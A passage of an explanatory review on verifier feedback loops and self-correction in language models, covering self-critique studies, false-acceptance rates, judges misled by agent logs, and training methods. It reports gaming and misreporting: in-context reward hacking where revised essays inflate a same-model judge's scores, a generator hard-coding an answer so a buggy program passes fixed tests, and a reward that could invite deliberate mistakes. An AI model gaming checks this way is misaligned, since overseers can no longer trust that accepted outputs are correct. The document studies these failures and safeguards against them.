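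Success on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5% when the model judged its own plans. It reached 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, compared with the 91.5% a perfect verifier would have given. On Mystery Blocksworld, success rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with voting. False rejections were very rare.

The numbered checking procedure helped more than a general instruction to verify the plan. On a larger set of 1,000 Blocksworld problems, self-criticism with the full prompt raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. Success reached 74.4% without the formal rules, and 64.0% without either the rules or the numbered procedure. When the prompt just asked the model to verify the plan with step-by-step reasoning, success reached 57.5%, hardly better than the first attempt.

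That may be why GPT-4 gained nothing on Blocksworld from step-by-step verification in Stechly and colleagues' test, although the two studies also used different models and planning prompts. Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare their loop with fresh resampling using the same amount of compute. Still, all versions began at about 56%, so the comparison between checking prompts is good evidence that the quality of the check accounted for most of the gain.

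### Models of 2025 and 2026

Better models don't automatically benefit from reviewing their own answers. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tests the same two-rate condition with seven models on mathematics problems and yes-or-no reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini broke even. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

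The models that avoided a loss changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The break-even point depends on accuracy and on r, the share of errors a model repairs, so the sharp boundary Liu and Meng see at 0.5% can't be general. For a model that is right 95% of the time and repairs 10% of its errors, the break-even point is about 0.5%. At 80% accuracy with the same r, it is 2.5%.

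Changing the prompt helped one of the models that had lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini originally changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points, presumably over several rounds, since a 2% rate can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round. With a prompt to verify first, the rate fell to zero and the model gained 0.2 points. The new prompt therefore kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones but didn't make it noticeably better at fixing errors.

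Finding out whether a model is on the right side of the boundary takes many labelled examples. If a model changes none of the 200 right answers in a trial to wrong ones, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 1.5%.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 66.5% to 64.5% after the model reviewed its answers once. The model changed about 22% of its answers, and two thirds of the new ones were wrong. Contrary to what the paper argues, extra rounds can improve accuracy even when most revisions end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy.

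Accuracy falls because models revise right answers. Nilayam and colleagues put these at under 2% of all revisions, but their figures for GPT-4.1 imply far more. About a third of its changes fixed a wrong answer, which alone would have raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points instead, so changes from right to wrong must have lowered it by about 9.4 points and made up about 43% of all changes. That gives c ≈ 0.86 and r ≈ 0.22, so r/(1 − c) is about 1.6, below the 2.0 needed to break even at the model's initial accuracy.

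Results are better when the model can easily check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The tasks included SAT, where the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them is straightforward. The other tasks below are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The values of c and r come from the published counts of changed answers.

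| Task and model | First answer | After one revision | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 0.73 | 0.16 |

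On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every right answer and corrected three quarters of the wrong ones. A model that answered again from scratch would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones, so Haiku must have been telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same model kept only 23% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, yet its score rose slightly, which was possible because it had so few right answers to lose. Its first score of 11% is about what guessing among nine options would give. The gain is small enough to be chance, so it isn't evidence that the model recognized its mistakes.

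Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how checkable each BBEH task was. Self-correction helped more on tasks rated more checkable (a rank correlation of 0.65). This agrees with the results on REFINEBENCH's open-ended problems, where models barely improved without feedback.

A model that rejects nearly all of its own answers can't be separating good ones from bad, so how often it changes its answers can be a useful warning even when nobody knows the right ones. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower on average.

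### Noticing an error and fixing it

A low r can mean that the model doesn't notice its errors, or that it notices them but can't fix them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to separate detection, localization (finding the faulty step) and correction. Three older models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li then tested each model on its own wrong solutions.

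| Model | Wrong solutions | Error noticed | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected. It probably solved some problems again and happened to get them right, without identifying a mistake. GPT-3.5 fixed only a third as many errors as it detected.

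The hints named the step that the model itself had judged wrong. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did worse with these hints, probably because many of the hints pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed three more problems with hints than without them.

Li's main conclusion is that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. This is reasonable and would help explain why good models gain so little from self-review. But DeepSeek-Chat's low rate without hints is based on five successes in 30 attempts, so the true rate could easily be as high as GPT-3.5's.

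The experiment also can't measure false rejection, because it included only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would get a perfect detection score. The three-round results have the same limitation as true-answer stopping, since no right answer could be lost. If Claude 3 Haiku had a 29% chance of fixing an error in each round and kept every success, it would fix 64% in three rounds, close to the 61% in the table.

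Models may miss errors partly because the errors are in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* inserted the same errors into either the user's message or the model's own output. The 14 open, non-reasoning models it tested often corrected an error in the user's message but not in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had much of the ability they needed but didn't use it.

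*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect: models identified an error in a claim more often when the prompt attributed the claim to someone else. This worked better than telling them to distrust themselves. The experiment used only 30 tests per setting, all cases where the model had missed the error in an ordinary review. Attributing the claim to someone else could also make a model more likely to reject correct work. Adding correct claims to the test would show how much false rejections offset the gain.

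## Can acceptance rise while quality does not?

Acceptance can rise while quality stays flat or falls, because a wrong output that gets past the verifier counts as a success. Each round gives a fallible verifier another chance to accept a wrong output. The feedback can also steer the generator toward what the verifier accepts rather than what is correct.

Suppose `second_largest` still mishandles repeated values, and the verifier tests it on a few new random lists each round. Eventually none of the lists will repeat its highest value, and the program will pass by luck. Another round of random tests would probably expose the error. Now suppose the tests are fixed, and the diagnostic shows that `[4, 9, 9]` should give 4. The generator adds a line that returns 4 for exactly that list. Because of the feedback, the program now passes and will pass the same tests every time, but it is still wrong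 for `[5, 7, 7]`.

### How small errors add up

Let f be the verifier's false-acceptance rate. If the model never solves a task and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance within k rounds is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 0.1, the chance of a false acceptance is 41% within five rounds and 65% within ten. At the 34% false acceptance rate of *CollabVR*'s best verifier, a clip that never comes out right would have a 72% chance of being accepted within three attempts.

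Most sets of tasks also include some that the model can solve. Take the earlier example of 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 impossible tasks, again with a verifier that accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones:

| Attempt | New acceptances, correct | New acceptances, wrong | Wrong share of new acceptances | Cumulative acceptance | Tasks with a correct accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
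| 1 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 9% | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 20% | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 34% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 44% | 82.1% | 69.2% |

A perfect verifier would have accepted outputs for 72.7% of tasks after four attempts, and all of those outputs would have been correct. The verifier's mistakes raise the acceptance rate by 9 points but lower the share of tasks with correct outputs by 3.5 points, because a false acceptance ends the attempts on a task that the model might have solved later. With unlimited attempts, the acceptance rate would reach 100%, but only about 73% of tasks would have correct outputs, compared with 80% for a perfect verifier.

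The fourth attempt adds 2.5 correct outputs and 2.0 wrong ones. If an undetected wrong output does more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a correct one does good, that attempt is harmful overall, even if running it costs nothing.

The formula overstates the risk when the verifier's mistakes cluster on certain tasks. A verifier that accepts half of the wrong outputs on a fifth of the tasks, and none on the others, also has an average false acceptance rate of 10%. But only 19% of unsolvable tasks would get a false acceptance within five rounds, not 41%. Anchoring has a similar effect, since a fixed test suite will reject the same failed program again if the model resubmits it.

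### Failures that never reach the repair stage

The first verdict can cause most of the damage. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) studied agents that make short videos from requests with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In a typical failure, she holds the mug but never drinks. A vision-language model judges whether the second event happens. Some designers also show this judge the agent's log to help it find where a long job went wrong. The log records the plan and a success status for each tool call, but the status only means that the video generator returned a file.

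Xu simulated a repair loop of up to four rounds on 36 failed clips. After each rejection, the agent drew a new clip of the same scene, which had an 85% chance of showing the event.

| Judge | Evidence shown to the judge | Failed clips accepted at once | Approved at the end | Event present at the end | New clips per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video and log | 72% | 100% | 28% | 0.36 |
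| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video only | 14% | 100% | 86% | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Video and log | 25% | 97% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Video and log, with the 8B judge's verdict added | 69% | 100% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Video only | 8% | 94% | 92% | 1.53 |

If the judge accepts a share a of the failures on the first check, no repair method can fix more than 1 − a of them, because accepted clips are never sent for repair. In the top row, 26 of the 36 failures passed the first check. The agent successfully replaced the other ten and the judge approved every clip, but only 28% of the final clips showed the event. This outcome doesn't require the agent to game the judge. When a language model chose each repair step, it selected a new clip all 13 times, and the result was the same.

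The exact match between the results and the ceiling is partly luck. The judge can also approve a new clip that fails, so a loop will often finish somewhat below 1 − a. The ceiling also applies only to tasks that fail at first. If half of all first clips had been right, the overall success rate with the judge in the top row could have reached 64%.

The fourth row shows a risk for systems that use a weaker judge during the work and a stronger judge at the end. The stronger judge accepted 25% of failures with the ordinary log, but 69% when the log included the weaker judge's verdict.

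Misleading logs had little effect on frontier judges. In a separate test with 59 failed clips, the log also included a report that an automatic check had found both events. This raised the false acceptance rates of three Qwen judges from 7–19% to 78–90%, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose only from 12% to 14%. GPT-5.5 stayed at 9% and Claude Opus 5 at 10%, though Xu tested these two on fewer clips, and Opus's 10% is one clip out of ten. The ceiling still applies to these judges, at roughly 90%.

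### Models that approve their own mistakes

A model that judges its own answers can accept most of the wrong ones. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. Every model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed.

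Jin and colleagues then ran a five-turn loop that put the verdict and its explanation into the next prompt. On two of the five datasets, they tracked the runs that started with a wrong answer. By turn five, 75.9% to 98.5% of these runs had received at least one false acceptance, depending on the model.

If the judge's mistakes were independent, a 71% error rate would have produced a false acceptance in 99.8% of runs, so verdicts within a run are probably correlated. A judge that rejects an answer once is likely to reject it again if the model repeats it. Across all five datasets, repeated feedback added only 9 to 15 percentage points to the share of runs with a false acceptance, so most of those runs had their first false acceptance early.

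Depending on the dataset, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up right. Average accuracy, including answers that were right at first, fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The fall may be partly due to the retry prompt, which contained a request for "a corrected answer", apparently even after a favorable verdict.

### When the generator adapts to the judge

If wrong outputs pass only by luck, the verifier's false-acceptance rate on them should stay level or fall from round to round, because the tasks whose wrong outputs are most likely to pass leave the loop first. If the generator adapts to the verifier, the rate can rise. If it rose in equal steps from 10% in the first round to 50% in the fifth, the chance of a false acceptance on an unsolvable task would be 85% over the five rounds, compared with 41% if the rate stayed at 10%. But genuine partial repairs can also raise the rate,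 because they produce near misses that are harder to tell from correct outputs.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to revise 23 college application essays written by people. The same model served as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the draft from 1 to 10 with a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote the essay. Three human readers scored the drafts with the same rubric, and no reader saw more than one draft from the same run.

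GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays about the same scores. Over the following rounds, GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores leveled off after one revision or declined in later rounds. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising toward the end.

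Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking: a score rises without any training, while the quality it is supposed to measure does not. They also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. With GPT-3.5, the gap between score and quality was clear when both saw one earlier round and wider when both saw three. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one saw a single round and the other saw three, so sharing the same history mattered more than the length of that history.

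They suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that the essays drift toward exploiting them. In their own experiment, however, a separate GPT-3.5 judge scored each draft without the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Essays that exploited GPT-3.5's blind spots should have received inflated scores from that judge too. The judge in the loop may instead have raised its scores because the conversation showed the author following its advice. Both models are long out of date, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current judges.

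### Papers revised for model reviewers

In a later study with human checks, scores rose partly because the papers improved and partly because the reviewers liked a certain style. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a scientific conference with model reviewers. When a paper averaged below 6 out of 10, a model revised it to address the reviews. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written ones. After two revisions, the reviewers had accepted every model-written paper.

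Human checkers examined the issues that the reviewers had raised about the 22 model-written papers. They set aside 56 issues that no change to the text could fix, and found improvements on 81 of the other 174. So the revisions made the papers better, but on only about a third of all the issues.

Selection probably accounts for some of the increase. Only low-scoring papers went back for revision, and some of them had presumably scored low by chance, so their average score would tend to rise on a second review even without revision. Reviewing the original versions of those papers again would measure this effect.

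Style accounts for more of the increase. Li and colleagues had a model polish the wording of human-written papers while preserving their content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, about two thirds as much as human-written papers gained from a full revision. A model that revises a paper would therefore probably raise the paper's score even if the model ignored the reviews. This is a weaker kind of adaptation than learning from feedback, but it also raises the acceptance rate.

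The model-written papers show how far acceptance can diverge from quality. The agent that wrote them predicted its results instead of running experiments, yet the model reviewers accepted 78% of its papers in the first round, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. Human judges then compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Li and colleagues chose the pairs for which the model reviewers' scores differed most, so these figures probably overstate the typical disagreement between the judges and the model reviewers.

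### Keeping a check outside the loop

The simplest safeguard is to score accepted outputs with a held-out check, such as hidden tests. The generator gets no feedback from it, so it can't adapt to the check during the run.

In the 100-task example, the loop accepts 69.2 correct outputs and 12.9 wrong ones within four attempts. Suppose a held-out check also accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's. It would leave 1.3 wrong outputs, reducing their share of accepted outputs from 16% to 2%. If it made the same mistakes as the first verifier, it would remove none of the wrong outputs.

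The main drawback of a held-out check is that the tests, labels or human time reserved for it can't provide feedback. People may also be tempted to send outputs that fail it back for another attempt, which makes the check part of the loop. With two independent verifiers, a task that the model can't solve would still have only a 5% chance of false acceptance within five rounds, but nobody would have an outside measure of the real rate.

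### Showing the judge less

Xu addresses this by showing the judge only the evidence that can settle the requirement. The judge sees the video to check whether someone drinks, and the log to check whether the agent made a plan first. With the smaller judge, this raised true success from 28% to 86%. It also tripled the number of new clips, but only because the loop now replaced clips it had previously approved by mistake.

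Telling the judge to ignore the log was much less effective. The three Qwen judges still accepted 41% to 63% of failed clips when the log reported success. Removing the log can't help with misleading text in the video, so Xu also blurred any text that a detector found in the frames. When a subtitle described the missing event, blurring reduced false acceptances from 50% to 14%, the same rate as without a subtitle.

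For the medical images, hiding the proposed answer was not enough. Jin and colleagues had each model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. Their remedy, MirageCheck, turns a disagreement into a narrower question:

1. The model answers again without seeing the accepted answer.
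2. If the two answers differ, it writes a visual question that would distinguish them, without looking at the image.
3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that visual question from the image, without seeing either answer.
4. It then matches this observation to one of the two answers, without knowing which came first.

MirageCheck keeps the original acceptance only if the observation supports the original answer. In the five-turn loop, this lowered the share of initially wrong runs with a false acceptance from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so MirageCheck prevented accuracy from declining but did not raise it.

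MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer. It also rejected correct answers more often, with false rejections rising from 15% to 31% on one dataset. It did not help MedGemma, one of the six models in the loop. MedGemma's false acceptances rose on three of the five datasets.

### Three passes in a row

Another remedy is to require several consecutive passes. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and its mistakes are independent across checks, only 0.1% of wrong outputs will pass three checks. Requiring three passes also rejects more correct outputs. If the verifier rejects 5% of correct outputs on each check, about 14% of them will fail at least one of the three.

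Independence is a strong assumption when the same model runs every check on the same output. Suppose the verifier always accepts a particular 5% of wrong outputs because it can't detect their errors, and randomly accepts enough of the others to bring the total to 10%. Requiring three checks to pass would then reduce false acceptances only to about 5%, and further checks would hardly help.

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) required mathematics exam questions for Vietnamese twelfth graders to pass three checks in a row. The same model wrote and checked each question, using a different prompt for each task. A failed check reset the count to zero and led to a repair, with at most three repairs per question.

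The checks did find real errors. For one question about a transformed graph, the verifier rejected official answers of 2 and then 0.5. It then rejected −4 because 4 was also a solution. The last repair added the condition that x is negative, and the question passed three times.

The system produced an accepted question for 47 of 50 requests (94%) with each model, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Mathematics teachers then reviewed the questions without knowing which model had written them. They passed only 56.8% of the reviewed questions from Qwen3-8B and 56.4% of those from gpt-oss-20b.

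Most of this gap came from the teachers' ratings for difficulty and clarity, not from wrong mathematics. They rated about 95% of the questions as correct, but a question also needed at least 4 out of 5 on each of the other two criteria. The automatic verifier was supposed to check these too, but it was evidently more lenient than the teachers, so repeating its check can't close this kind of gap.

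Verification used about 38% of all tokens. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare three passes with one, so the benefit of the extra checks is unknown. In a related test from the medical study, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks still accepted 76% of wrong answers. But those checks ran at temperature zero, so their results had little chance to differ.

### A stopping rule with a limit on errors

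Hegazy and colleagues' stopping rule makes acceptance stricter to account for the number of rounds. It measures the evidence for each output with an e-value, which works like the payout of a bet.

A bettor sees the verifier scores of 100 outputs in random order. Of these outputs, 99 come from the same round of past runs and are known to be wrong, and the other is a new output that may be right or wrong. The bettor divides one dollar among the scores and receives 100 times the amount placed on the new output. If the new output is also wrong, its score comes from the same distribution as the others, so no strategy can pick it out better than chance, and the average payout is at most one dollar. If it is correct, its score will often stand out, and a good bettor can win much more.

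The best strategy is to bet in proportion to how much more common each score is among correct outputs than among wrong ones. Call this ratio L for the new output and L₁ to Lₙ for the n logged wrong outputs. The e-value is then

E = (n + 1) × L / (L + L₁ + … + Lₙ).

For wrong outputs the ratio averages 1, so the 99 logged ratios add up to about 99. If the new output's score is 30 times as common among correct outputs as among wrong ones, its ratio is 30 and E is 100 × 30/(99 + 30), or about 23. In practice the ratios are estimates, and poor estimates tend to lower E for correct outputs, but they don't raise its average for wrong outputs above 1.

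A wrong output therefore has at most a 1 in 300 chance of reaching a payout of 300. Over 30 rounds, the chance that any wrong output does so is at most 30/300, or 10%, so a loop that stops at the first payout of 300 returns a wrong output in at most 10% of runs. This holds even if the generator adapts to the verifier's feedback, because the past runs contain the same kind of adaptation. For loops that return several outputs, the rule limits the expected share of wrong ones.

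That limit applies to the average error rate over all runs, and runs that return nothing count as having no errors. A loop could return an output in only 20% of runs, be wrong in half of those, and still meet a 10% limit. Users who care about the reliability of each returned output also need to know how often the loop returns one.

The rule needs a lot of labelled data. The payout can't exceed the number of logged wrong outputs plus one, so reaching 300 takes at least 299 logged wrong outputs for that round. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can lower the threshold while keeping errors within the limit. Both sets must come from the same process as the new run, so a different generator, verifier or mix of tasks would generally require new labelled runs.

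The first test of the method was a simulation in which high verifier scores gradually became worse evidence of correctness. With 100 runs for the bets and 500 for adjusting the threshold, the average error was 8.2%, below the 10% limit.

The more realistic test was protein design, where a model proposes a structure that must hold a given functional fragment in place. A verifier that needs little compute scored each proposal by choosing amino-acid sequences for it and predicting how they would fold. In each of 30 rounds after the first, half of the eight proposals built on the previous winner and half started afresh. AlphaFold 3, which needs more compute, supplied the labels, so "correct" here means that the predicted fold was good, not that the protein worked in a laboratory.

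Hegazy and colleagues ran 300 such loops with each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They tested the rule on each run in turn, using 199 of the others for the bets and 100 for the threshold. Each stopping decision therefore relied on 8,970 labelled designs. As they raised the error limit from 5% to 20%, the loop returned more designs and more of them were wrong. The error rate changed little when the loop collected five or ten designs instead of one.

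The 300 tasks were variations on only nine fragments, so the past runs closely resembled the new ones. A fragment outside those nine would be a harder test. The rule can't make an uninformative verifier useful. If right and wrong outputs get similar scores, the payouts stay near one dollar and the loop usually ends without returning anything.

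## What changes when models are trained on feedback or on accepted outputs?

Training can improve a model's first attempts, its use of feedback, or both, and the final acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. Most loops described so far use a frozen generator, whose weights never change. Training updates them, so an improvement can carry over to prompts that contain no feedback.

Developers use feedback loops for training in two main ways. In reinforcement learning over several rounds, the model attempts a task and tries again, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. In fine-tuning on accepted outputs, the developer runs a loop, keeps the outputs the verifier accepted, and trains the model to write them in a single response.

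### The first attempt on a new task

A simple test separates learning from the effects of the retry prompt. Before and after training, the model attempts new tasks once, with the original prompt and no failed output or diagnostic. The prompt is the same both times, so a rise beyond chance must come from the changed weights. Repeating the test with feedback then shows whether the model also got better at repairs. Two invented models show why both measurements are necessary:

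| Model | First attempt | Failures repaired by one retry | Accepted after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Trained, better first attempts | 70% | 20% | 76% |
| Trained, better repairs | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The trained models finish one point apart, but only the one with better first attempts would be more useful without a verifier.

Training can improve first attempts without making the model more skilled at the task, because it can also teach a recurring requirement that the prompt leaves out, such as an output format. Counting badly formatted outputs separately shows how much of the rise in acceptance better formatting could explain.

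### Why imitating corrections fails

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method used to train Gemini models to review their own answers. During training, a checker compared the answers with the true ones, but at test time the model received only an instruction to look for a possible error.

The researchers first tried the obvious approach of collecting successful corrections and training the model to imitate them. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, as percentages of all 500.

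| Training | First answer right | Right after review | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
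| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

Imitation failed in two ways. One was that the training data contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed the model's first answers, so its later mistakes no longer matched the data. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

The other failure was that the model learned not to revise its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had this problem too. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by giving the best possible first answer and never changing it.

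SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes changes to the model's first answers, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where α is ideally above 1. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and α is 2, the totals are:

- wrong, then right: 3
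- right, then right: 2
- wrong, then wrong: 0
- right, then wrong: −1

This seems to reward deliberate mistakes. A penalty for straying too far from the original model limits that risk. First answers improved on the mathematics problems, so there is no sign that it happened there.

Review lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

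In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Training improved the model's revisions but not its first attempts. Success after review rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt success went from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

### Rewarding the last program

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models to use test results. The model had up to three attempts at each competition programming problem, and after a failure it saw the results of the public tests. The reward was 1 if the last program passed all the public and private tests and −1 if it failed any. A reply without valid code received a penalty of 0.2. The private tests kept hard-coded answers from earning the reward.

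The next table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training. Without feedback, the model wrote three independent programs, so both methods had the same number of attempts.

| Model and problems | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, 117 validation problems | 9.4 → 16.2 | 8.9 → 17.2 |
| 8B, 165 test problems | 11.6 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
| 70B, 117 validation problems | 25.6 → 25.8 | 25.9 → 37.5 |
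| 70B, 165 test problems | 25.9 → 30.3 | 27.5 → 40.1 |

Before training, feedback gave almost no advantage over independent attempts. Training raised success with feedback for both models on both the validation and test problems. Without feedback, the changes followed no clear pattern, with the smaller model improving only on the validation problems and the larger one mainly on the test problems. Averaged over all 282 problems, training raised success with feedback by about 7 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one, but raised success without feedback by only about 2 and 3 points.

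Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models placebo feedback from running a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired clearly fewer programs, so they had been using the content of the real feedback. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. Training had apparently also taught the models to try something different after a failure, whereas the untrained models often returned the same program.

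Training helped less with a larger budget. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, it raised the larger model's test score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to less varied outputs, a known effect of reinforcement learning.

Imitation did poorly here too. Fine-tuning both models on successful runs by the larger one barely changed their test scores with feedback, which went from 10.5% to 10.0% and from 27.5% to 27.2%.

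### Training the verifier as well

Written proofs have no test suite, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier before the generator. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward increased the closer its score came to theirs. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate.

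The generator writes a proof and then evaluates it. If the response has the right format, the reward is

0.76 × P + 0.24 × S × M,

where P is the verifier's score for the proof, S measures how closely the generator's own score matches it, and M is the quality of the written evaluation. A generator that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails gets 0.24. If it says that the same proof is perfect, it gets nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate evaluation gets 1.

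In the refinement loop, the generator keeps revising its proof until it gives the proof a perfect score or reaches the attempt limit. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight.

The extra tokens probably explain part of this gain, since a complete proof of a hard problem often doesn't fit in one attempt of 128,000 tokens. The scores also came from Shao and colleagues' own verifier. The generator had trained against that kind of verifier, so it may have learned to write proofs that the verifier overrates. Mathematicians did grade the results of a much larger search, which solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. That is good evidence for the verifier, but it doesn't measure the gain from one attempt to eight.

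A refinement loop can work at this level without training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, three frozen models also solved five of those six problems.

### Refinement at the 2026 olympiad

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how much a similar loop adds to the general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra (the "original") and to two versions with extra training. They fine-tuned one version on proofs, revisions and proof evaluations from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and trained the other by reinforcement learning with a verifier's score as the reward.

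Each version wrote 128 proofs per problem in round 1 and 128 revisions in every later round. It also verified its own proofs. A combined system used all three versions and more attempts. Three other companies' models then graded the results on 30 problems, for a maximum of 210 points. The number of accepted problems is in parentheses.

| Round | Original | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned | Combined |
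|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, plus best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

Fine-tuning doubled the number of problems accepted in round 1, but after eight rounds the original model had nearly as many accepted. Reinforcement learning kept a larger lead once the graders included the best unaccepted proofs.

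The late gains partly result from how Moshkov and colleagues chose the problems. The original model had first solved ten of the 30 between rounds 3 and 8 of an earlier run. Another experiment avoids this bias by using 51 problems that the original model had failed in round 1. The loop accepted proofs for 18 of them after one round of refinement and for 44 by round 9. Some of these proofs may be wrong, since the original model was a lenient verifier. But when experts graded 14 proofs that the loop had accepted after refinement, 13 were fully correct, and the other was for a problem with a faulty statement.

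No experiment fully compared refinement with fresh resampling. Doubling the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 added only one accepted problem, whereas 128 revisions added five. The two tests used different acceptance rules, so this is only rough evidence that refinement did better.

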